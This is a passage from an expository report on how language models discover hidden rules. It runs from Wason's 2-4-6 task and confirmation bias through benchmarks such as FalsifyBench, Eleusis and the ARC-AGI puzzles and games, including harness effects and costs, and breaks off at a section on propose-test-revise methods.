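These experiments go back to the psychologist Peter Wason. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

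Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, and 22 announced a wrong one. Nearly all the wrong rules were too narrow, such as "numbers increasing in intervals of two". These 22 students had tried fewer than four sets on average, mostly ones that fitted their own idea. The six successful students had tried eight on average, including many that did not fit their idea. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, their next set still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases.

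Psychologists came to call this behaviour confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of this "bias" is better described as a strategy of positive testing. A positive test tries a case that should fit the rule if the current hypothesis is right, and a negative test tries one that should not. Either kind can refute a wrong hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table shows this for a solver who believes the rule is "increasing by two".

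| True rule | The hypothesis is | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Always get "yes" | 2, 4, 7 gets "yes" and refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes it | Always get "no" |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes it | 4, 6, 2 gets "yes" and refutes it |

In the first row, every set that increases by two also increases. The solver could keep trying sets like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 indefinitely, and every answer would agree with the hypothesis. Only a set that doesn't increase by two can expose the mistake, and not every such set will. For example, 6, 4, 2 gets "no", as the hypothesis predicts.

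In the second row, the hypothesis "increasing by two" wrongly includes odd numbers. Any set that breaks this hypothesis also breaks the true rule, so a negative test such as 2, 4, 7 gets the "no" that the solver expects. The solver can discover the mistake only by trying a set that fits the hypothesis, such as 1, 3, 5.

Wason deliberately created the first situation by pairing a broad rule with an example that suggests narrower ones. Klayman and Ha consider positive testing a good all-purpose strategy in more realistic conditions. For example, suppose there are 100 possible cases, the true rule covers ten, and the hypothesis also covers ten, five of which fit the true rule. A random positive test refutes the hypothesis half the time, while a random negative test refutes it in only 5 of 90 cases, or about 6%.

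### Guessing the category

Bertolazzi and colleagues designed FalsifyBench (June 2026) so that a model's first hypothesis would usually be too narrow. They used categories instead of numbers, partly because models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. The hidden rule in each of the 100 games was a broad category (animal, artifact, body part, food or plant), and the three starting examples came from a narrower category within it. The model had up to 20 turns. On each turn, it could either test three new items and state its hypothesis, or guess the rule.

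In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat started with "thermoreceptor", "lateral line" and "third eye", which are all sense organs. On turn 4, it wrongly guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors". On turn 6, it tried "heart, kidney, lung", which would not fit a rule about perception. They did fit the actual rule, and on turn 7 it correctly guessed "anatomical body parts".

GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, GPT-OSS 120B won 68% and GLM-5 won 58%. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Two small reasoning models did worst: Qwen3.5-9B won 21% and GPT-5 Nano won 12%. Win rates also varied by category. GPT-5.2-Chat won every game about animals, but most models won no more than 30% of the games about artifacts, which range from churches to guitars.

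Across the 12 models, those that relied more on positive tests won fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the non-reasoning models. The pattern also held within models. For example, about 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in the games it won and 50% in those it lost. A statistical model fitted to all 1,200 games gives a typical player about a 71% chance of winning if a quarter of its tests are positive, and 24% if three quarters are.

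The games were built to favour negative testing, so this result does not show that it is better in general. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 Mini label how each hypothesis related to the true category. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the test turns. The share of tests that refuted a wrong hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS 20B, and it was lower for models that ran a larger share of positive tests (correlation −0.94).

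To win, however, a player must also replace a refuted hypothesis with a better one. GPT-OSS 20B refuted hypotheses most often but won fewer games than GPT-5.2-Chat or GPT-OSS 120B. In lost games, models more often proposed categories that only partly overlapped with the true one. They also considered the spelling or sound of the words, which GPT-5.2-Chat did at least once in 92% of its lost games.

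One of those games began with "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid", and the rule was "artifact". By turn 10, GPT-5.2-Chat had learned that gears and springs fitted but rocks and trees did not. It guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which was slightly too narrow. It then tried "chair, car, computer", guessed that the words all contain the letter "o", and ran out of turns without guessing "man-made objects". Such guesses may be a result of losing as well as a cause, because a model in a long game has more turns to try unlikely rules.

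Each model also judged its own games. In separate calls with no memory of the game, it decided whether the items fit the hidden category and whether a guess was correct. Wrong judgments could have misled a model that was otherwise playing well, so a person reviewed one test and one guess from each game. For most models, 85% to 95% of the judgments were right, and games with a known judging error were not clearly harder to win.

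That check probably missed many errors. A referee that is right 90% of the time has a 57% chance of making at least one mistake in eight judgments, so many games counted as error-free may not have been. The referee also decided which tests were positive. Still, referee mistakes cannot easily explain why GLM-5 won almost five times as many games as GPT-5 Nano, because their judgments agreed with the person's about equally well.

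### Remedies for confirmation bias

FalsifyBench shows that positive testing and losing go together, but not that changing how a model tests would help it win. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tried to change it, using two remedies that psychologists had developed for people:

- **Think in opposites.** The model picks one property of its last set of numbers and builds a new set with the opposite property. After an increasing set, for example, it might try a decreasing one.
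- **Dual goal.** The model looks for two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for sets called MED. DAX sets fit the hidden rule and MED sets are all the others. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which this wording greatly improved people's success. People made even fewer negative tests than usual, but a positive test of the MED rule does the same job as a negative test of the DAX rule.

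Each of the 80 games began with three numbers that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. For instance, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of three". The model stated a hypothesis before each of up to 45 tests and succeeded if any of its hypotheses was right. Three of the eight models played both with and without reasoning, which makes 11 set-ups.

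| Set-up | No remedy | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| Average of six reasoning set-ups | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average of five non-reasoning set-ups | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Both remedies clearly helped the reasoning models. In models without reasoning, thinking in opposites helped a little and the dual goal tended to hurt. These models often gained nothing from testing. Without a remedy, every rule that GPT-4o found was its first guess, made before it had tested anything.

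It is less clear that the remedies worked by reducing confirmation bias. Set-ups with more negative tests tended to succeed more often, and thinking in opposites raised Qwen3-32B's ratio of negative to positive tests from 0.14 to 0.54 with reasoning turned on. But QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% with the same remedy, while its ratio hardly changed. Turning on reasoning also made Qwen3-32B more successful, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

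One explanation comes from Klayman and Ha. If a model believes "all odd" and the hidden rule is "mixed signs", the positive test 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes the hypothesis. Many rules in these games overlap this way, so the ratio is a poorer guide to useful testing than it was in Wason's experiment. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the general point but keep Wason's measure because most of their hidden rules are broad.

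To make the improvement permanent, they also fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests that the models had written when told to think in opposites. Afterwards, the models did about as well without that instruction as they had with it. Some of the benefit carried over to another game, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine.

After fine-tuning, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also became better at correcting its mistakes in maths. With up to five further attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33%. The larger model improved from 73% to 80%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The fine-tuned models were compared only with the original models, so it is unclear whether the smaller model's gain came from learning to seek counterexamples or from some other effect of fine-tuning.

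### Deciding when to stop testing

Jhaveri and colleagues did not penalise wrong guesses, but outside such games a person who acts on a wrong rule usually pays for it. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, included this cost by adapting Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. A secret rule, such as "colours must alternate", determines which card may come next. On each turn, the model plays one of the 12 cards in its hand and learns whether the rule allows it. It also states its best hypothesis and its confidence, and decides whether to make an official guess. A model that finds the rule within 30 turns scores

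31 − (turns taken) − 2 × (wrong guesses).

A correct guess on turn 10 after one wrong guess therefore earns 19 points. Louapre tested 11 models, one of them at two reasoning settings, on 26 rules with three different deals of the cards. To judge a guess, he had another model turn it into code, and a program checked whether the code would allow the same cards as the secret rule for the rest of the game.

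Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 17.0, followed by Kimi K2 with 16.2 and GLM 4.7 with about 15.5. GPT-5.2 was the best at finding rules but scored only about 15, because it waited an average of 3.5 turns to guess after it had the right hypothesis, losing a point each turn. It eventually solved 95% of the games. In games with the most complex rules, it solved 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 52%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 guessed too early and lost many points for wrong guesses.

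The best time to guess depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be right. If that probability is p, guessing now instead of a turn later saves one point with probability p and costs two with probability 1 − p. Guessing pays on average when

p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3.

This slightly overstates the threshold, because a wrong guess also tells the player that the hypothesis is wrong.

A player can apply this only if its confidence is accurate, and every model was overconfident. When models reported 80% confidence, their hypotheses were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2's confidence was the most accurate. Most models partly compensated by guessing only when they reported at least 80% or 90% confidence.

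Louapre's counting method probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. He included every turn on which a model reported at least 50% confidence, and a game ends soon after the model finds the rule. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of ten games. In nine it is right and the game ends at once, but in the tenth it is wrong for 20 turns. It is right in 90% of the games but on only 9 of 29 turns, or 31%.

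Louapre did not measure whether models preferred positive tests, but some of the models' hypotheses were too narrow, an error that positive tests cannot reveal. When the rule was that ranks come in pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 included this in its hypothesis but added conditions about suits and how often a rank could appear. Only a card that broke one of these conditions could have shown that it was unnecessary. For most models, the typical hypothesis was about as complex as the true rule, but GPT-OSS 120B's was about a third more complex.

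There were no human players for comparison. Louapre suggested comparing the results with those of ARC-AGI-3, in which models must also explore.

### Learning from other players' attempts

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, June 2026) combines fixed examples with a limited number of attempts in the text games described earlier. The accounts of past fights contain enough information to identify the rule, but they are mixed with four irrelevant accounts that follow no pattern. In half of the game types, a guardian's class and role determine the right weapon. In the other half, they determine an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon or drinking a potion afterwards.

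Class and role can combine in four ways. Taking weapons as the example:

- **Adding:** each contributes to the size, so a class worth 2 and a role worth 1 require a size 3 weapon.
- **Separate:** class determines the size and role the colour.
- **Conditional:** class determines whether role affects the size or the colour.
- **Exception:** class determines the size, except that one role always requires the same weapon.

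Players get only as many attempts as they would need to try every option. If there are n options and a player succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1).

With five options, success on the first attempt earns 1, on the second 0.38 and on the fifth 0. The final score is the average efficiency in successful games multiplied by the share of games won. For comparison, the table includes the average score, under the same formula, of a player who tries the options in random order without repeating any.

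| Game | Random order | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-OSS 120B | Seven people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, adding | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Weapon, separate | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Weapon, conditional | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Weapon, exception | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Extra step, adding | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Extra step, separate | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Extra step, conditional | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
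| Extra step, exception | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

At least one of the two models beat the human average in three of the four weapon games. Both scored only slightly better than random on the conditional rule. People scored about as well with extra steps as with weapons, but the models did much worse with extra steps.

GPT-5.4 Mini scored below the random player in all four games with extra steps. Besides any failure to find the rule, the model must have had trouble carrying out its plans or avoiding ones that had already failed, because a player without a rule could still try each option once. When Zheng and colleagues asked it to state the right steps, its accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than its score for acting them out. A limit of 512 tokens per response may also have lowered the models' scores.

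The human scores are rough, since seven people each played only one version of every game type. The players also lost points for reasons unrelated to induction, such as mistyping names or going to the wrong place.

### Which models these results cover

The newest models in these four studies are from 2025 and early 2026, so none of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest model Jhaveri and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Louapre's newest included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. FalsifyBench included GPT-5.2-Chat, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, and the text-game study included GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash.

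Results from 2024 already look dated. Jhaveri and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro found 73% of the rules in their own games, and they cite WILT, a 2024 version of the 2-4-6 task in which the best model found 26%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because models in WILT had to settle on a rule after at most 30 tests, while Gemini could be wrong dozens of times and still succeed.

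## What do the ARC puzzles and games show about current models?

The ARC tests cover both ways of finding a rule, from examples chosen by someone else and from the solver's own experiments. The leading models of late 2026 solve nearly all the puzzles with fixed examples. They also complete nearly all the interactive games if the software around them preserves their earlier reasoning, but do noticeably worse if it doesn't.

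The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 and later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests and publishes the scores. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must apply that rule to a new grid, and the answer is correct only if every cell is right.

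Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, with three examples on a black background:

1. The input has a hollow blue square and one red cell in the corner. In the output, the inside of the square is red and the corner is black.
2. The input has a large hollow square on the left, a small one on the right and a green corner cell. In the output, the inside of the large square is green and the corner is black.
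3. The input has a small hollow square on the left, a large one on the right and a yellow corner cell. In the output, the inside of the large square is yellow and the corner is black.

The test grid has three hollow squares, with the largest in the middle, and an orange corner cell.

The rules "fill the square with red" and "fill every square with the corner's colour" both fit the first example. The second example rules out both, but it doesn't show whether the filled square matters because it is large or because it is on the left. The third example shows that size matters. The solver should therefore fill the middle square with orange and make the corner black.

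### What Chollet wanted to measure

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks. Skill at one task is a poor measure of this, because a developer can produce it with enough training. If one program learns to solve 90% of chess puzzles from ten examples and another needs ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first learns far more efficiently. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule and only a few examples.

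People do well on the puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two of them. A puzzle could meet that standard even if eight out of ten people failed it, so an average person's score may be well below 100%.

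### How the grid scores rose

The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition (ARC Prize, 2024). ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles, and language models without additional reasoning methods scored 0% on it (ARC Prize, 2025).

By November 2026, the top scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were close to the maximum. ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Ten of the models listed since June scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and none scored higher, so that test can no longer rank the best models.

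In the separate annual competition, entrants must submit programs that run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot send the puzzles to a commercial model. The best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025 was 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed the 85% target.

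The strongest entries no longer needed a data centre. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to run on four graphics processors. The compressed model scored 87.22% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard within the 12-hour limit. Faisal notes that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard. A network that small has little general knowledge, so a fair number of the puzzles can be solved without much of it.

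### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It has 135 handmade games, 25 of which are public. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that on each turn the player receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of allowed actions. The player gets no explanation of the objects, the rules or the goal.

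In the game cd82, for example, one action rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects, realise that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner, and work out which way to turn the container before each dip. A player who has inferred the rules can still fail by planning badly.

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. If the median for a level is 40 actions, a model that completes it in 80 loses credit.

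Counting actions is a way to measure efficiency as Chollet describes it. Every action produces a new observation, so a player that needs fewer actions has inferred the rules from less evidence or planned better after learning them.

An average person would score below 100%, because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

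The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. The table shows how scores on the hidden games changed over the following months. The two score columns are for different test software, and a dash means no score.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
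| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The last three models' scores with the standard harness come from Faisal. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but that score is almost certainly from the adapter, since Faisal reports 81.2% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the adapter.

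### Why each model has two scores

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it selects from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it becomes too long.

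ARC Prize added the adapter after OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model kept its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

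When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet on which of such changes are fair. He rejects a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the company reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It keeps the Standard harness to allow like-for-like comparison, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions.

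### How much of the gap is memory?

GPT-6 Astra has the same weights in both harnesses and plays the same games, so its lower standard score cannot mean that the rules were too hard for it to find. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
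| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort made almost no difference with the adapter, but with the Standard harness the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort. One possible explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct it on every turn, and more effort helps it do so. Oddly, the score was higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%). A model with reasoning turned off may do more of its working in visible notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize does not test this.

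Memory and induction overlap in the Standard harness, because a model can preserve a rule it has found by writing it down. A rule such as "action 3 rotates the container" takes only a few words, so a model that loses one may have failed to state it or to recognise that it was worth keeping. Half-finished ideas, such as a list of hypotheses that have already failed, are harder to condense into notes. The harness therefore tests a skill related to stating rules, as well as the ability to find them.

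Besides helping a model remember, some harnesses guide how it works out and uses the rules. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the same public games where it scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

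That figure is somewhat inflated. When a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result. The games were also public, so developers could study them while building the harness. But a second attempt could hardly explain the whole rise from 38.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently infer most of the rules when the software made it test them, but it did not do this reliably by itself. Jhaveri and colleagues helped reasoning models in a similar way by telling them to think in opposites.

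### From wrong theories to working models

Replays of the games show some of the mistakes behind the low scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examines 160 replays and reasoning records. Researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common mistake was to identify what an action did without working out how it helped. In cd82, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never used these facts to work out how to copy the target, and it scored zero.

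The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as if it were Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The games only looked alike, and the model wasted its actions testing ideas from Breakout. A strong prior misled the model, as in the altered arithmetic.

A model could even win a level with a false theory. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was like an ambiguous set of examples, since both the true rule and the false one worked. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them. It scored 2.04% on the game.

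The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus settled on one theory and kept following it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it described the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

OpenAI's later findings cast some doubt on this diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A model that loses its reasoning after every move would probably keep returning to questions it has already answered. ARC Prize also had to use a special mode to get GPT-5.5's explanations, because the model returned no reasoning in the official test. Lost memory is a less likely explanation for Opus's mistake in ka59, because Opus carried its false theory from one level to the next.

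Four months later, by contrast, ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra turn the games into compact symbolic descriptions, using a shorthand it had invented to record objects, positions, rules and plans. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, three changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another, it recorded the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing.

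Astra's play is better evidence that it had found the right rules than these published notes, which mostly describe situations and plans. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. A player with a false theory might get through one forgiving level, as Opus did, but would be unlikely to play so efficiently across nearly all of them.

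In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened, a kind of check that Opus had lacked in ka59. The result reflects the model together with its tools, which the people in ARC Prize's study did not have.

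Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models and argued for symbolic methods, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed the evidence that the system builds symbolic models of its surroundings, but said the key question was how robust that ability is. He expected the system to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

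### Did the models practise for the test?

A high score on the grids is weaker evidence of efficient learning if a model has already trained on thousands of similar puzzles. There are signs that some models have, and *ARC Prize 2025* gives an example from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Language models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colours for the digits, so its training data must have included that colour code.

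Hidden test sets partly address the risk that a model simply recalls the solutions. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on unpublished puzzles. To test a commercial model, however, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the company that runs the model, so it calls this set "semi-private". The offline competition is more secure because its programs have no internet access during the test. Chen's 91.25% is therefore strong evidence that a system can solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it has never seen.

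Keeping the test puzzles secret does not prevent a model from training on similar ones. A model trained on many grid transformations will already be disposed towards rules such as "fill the largest shape" before it sees the first example. In Bayesian terms, practice has given it a hypothesis space and a prior that suit the test. It still has to infer which rule fits each new puzzle, so this is induction, but it draws on earlier training as well as the puzzle's three examples. The percentage of puzzles solved does not take that training into account, although Chollet's measure was meant to do so.

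The same concern applies to ARC-AGI-3, though perhaps less strongly. ARC Prize says the hidden games make memorisation impossible, but developers could train models on other games with unknown rules. Astra's results alone cannot show how much of this practice its training included.

### Strong on grids, weak on games

Some models do well on the grids and fail almost completely at the games. ARC Prize's November list includes these scores:

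| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on both sets of puzzles but about 70 points apart on the games. A model's puzzle score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can discover rules by exploring on its own.

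The weaker players may score badly partly because they learned the grid format and not a general ability to find rules. But the games also require exploration, planning and a long memory, and a model that lacks any one of these will score badly. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on the hidden games, and OpenAI then showed that two memory settings nearly tripled its score on the public games. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, so some of the gap between Sonnet and Inkling could come from the software.

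A better test would be to run the smaller models with a harness that preserves their reasoning. If they still failed, ARC Prize could give them the rules of each game. A model that then played well would have a problem with exploration or induction, while one that still played badly would have a problem with planning.

### What the scores cost

Astra uses fewer actions than people but costs far more. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a run that cost $18,817. The run used the semi-private set, which contains at most 110 of the 135 games because 25 are public, so it cost at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

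This does not weaken the claim that Astra found the rules from few observations, since the number of actions measures that directly. Astra was efficient in the sense that it needed little experience, but it achieved this by using a lot of computation. The run at maximum reasoning effort was nevertheless the cheapest in both harnesses, at $26,098 with the Standard harness and $17,332 with the adapter.

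The offline competition suggests that good play need not be so expensive. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard after nine hours on a single graphics processor. It stored both confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files, so its memory did not depend on the model's private reasoning. Nobody has won the $700,000 grand prize for the games.

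### What ARC-AGI-4 will test

ARC Prize does not regard the near-perfect scores as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules. Under deterministic rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can trust a single clear observation. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not show how well a model would infer rules from unreliable evidence, such as the faulty keys in Qin and colleagues' experiment.

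The next version, ARC-AGI-4, will move further from rule-finding. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas and not just apply known ones. In the existing puzzles and games, the solver has to recover a rule that a designer has already chosen. An invention can't be checked against a rule chosen in advance, so ARC Prize will need another way to judge answers.

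## Which methods make models better at finding rules?

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged. For example, Zeng and colleagues' software made GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program and test them. Others adjust the weights, either temporarily for a single puzzle or in advance with thousands of practice problems. The gains are clearest when a program can check a proposed rule against the examples. There is less evidence that these gains carry over to problems without such a check.

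### Propose, test and revise

The basic loop goes back to *Hypothesis Search* (2023), by Wang and colleagues. In their method, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a language model proposes rules in ordinary language and translates them into Python programs, and the examples then confirm or refute each program. Qiu and colleagues used a version of this loop in their experiments with GPT-4. Given examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and a new input x*, it works like this:

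1. The model proposes several hypotheses in words and writes each one as a program h.
2. A computer runs every program on every example and counts how often h(xᵢ) = yᵢ.
3. If no program reproduces all n examples, the software shows the model where each one went wrong.
4. The model revises its programs and the software tests them again, until one fits or the budget runs out.
5. The software chooses among the programs that fit, for instance by taking the shortest, and runs the chosen one on x*.

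Suppose the hidden rule is "keep the numbers larger than the first one". The model sees three examples and proposes three rules:

| Hypothesis | [3, 8, 1, 5] | [6, 2, 9] | [4, 7, 4, 6] | Examples matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Correct output) | [8, 5] | [9] | [7, 6] | |
| Keep numbers above 4 | [8, 5] | [6, 9] | [7, 6] | 2 of 3 |
| Keep every second number | [8, 5] | [2] | [7, 6] | 2 of 3 |
| Drop the first number | [8, 1, 5] | [2, 9] | [7, 4, 6] | 0 of 3 |

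The software reports that "keep numbers above 4" returned [6, 9] when the answer was [9]. The unwanted 6 is the first number in its list, so the model might replace the fixed 4 with the first number:

`[n for n in x if n > x[0]]`

This program reproduces all three examples, so the loop ends. *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* shows a real example of this loop on a grid puzzle. The model's first program failed the check. The model then suggested that the rule might involve gravity, and its next program passed.

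The check helps because it is exact and takes almost no compute. If each proposal has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others, then 20 proposals will include a correct one 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Without the check, a model that picked one of the 20 at random would be right only 10% of the time.

In practice, a model's proposed rules are not independent, because it often repeats one idea in different words. Chen and colleagues address this with a method called Mixture of Concepts, in which the model first lists distinct concepts and then writes hypotheses for each. For the number lists, these concepts might be "size", "position" and "repetition".

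Repeated checking can be expensive. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, a refinement harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

### When the wrong program passes

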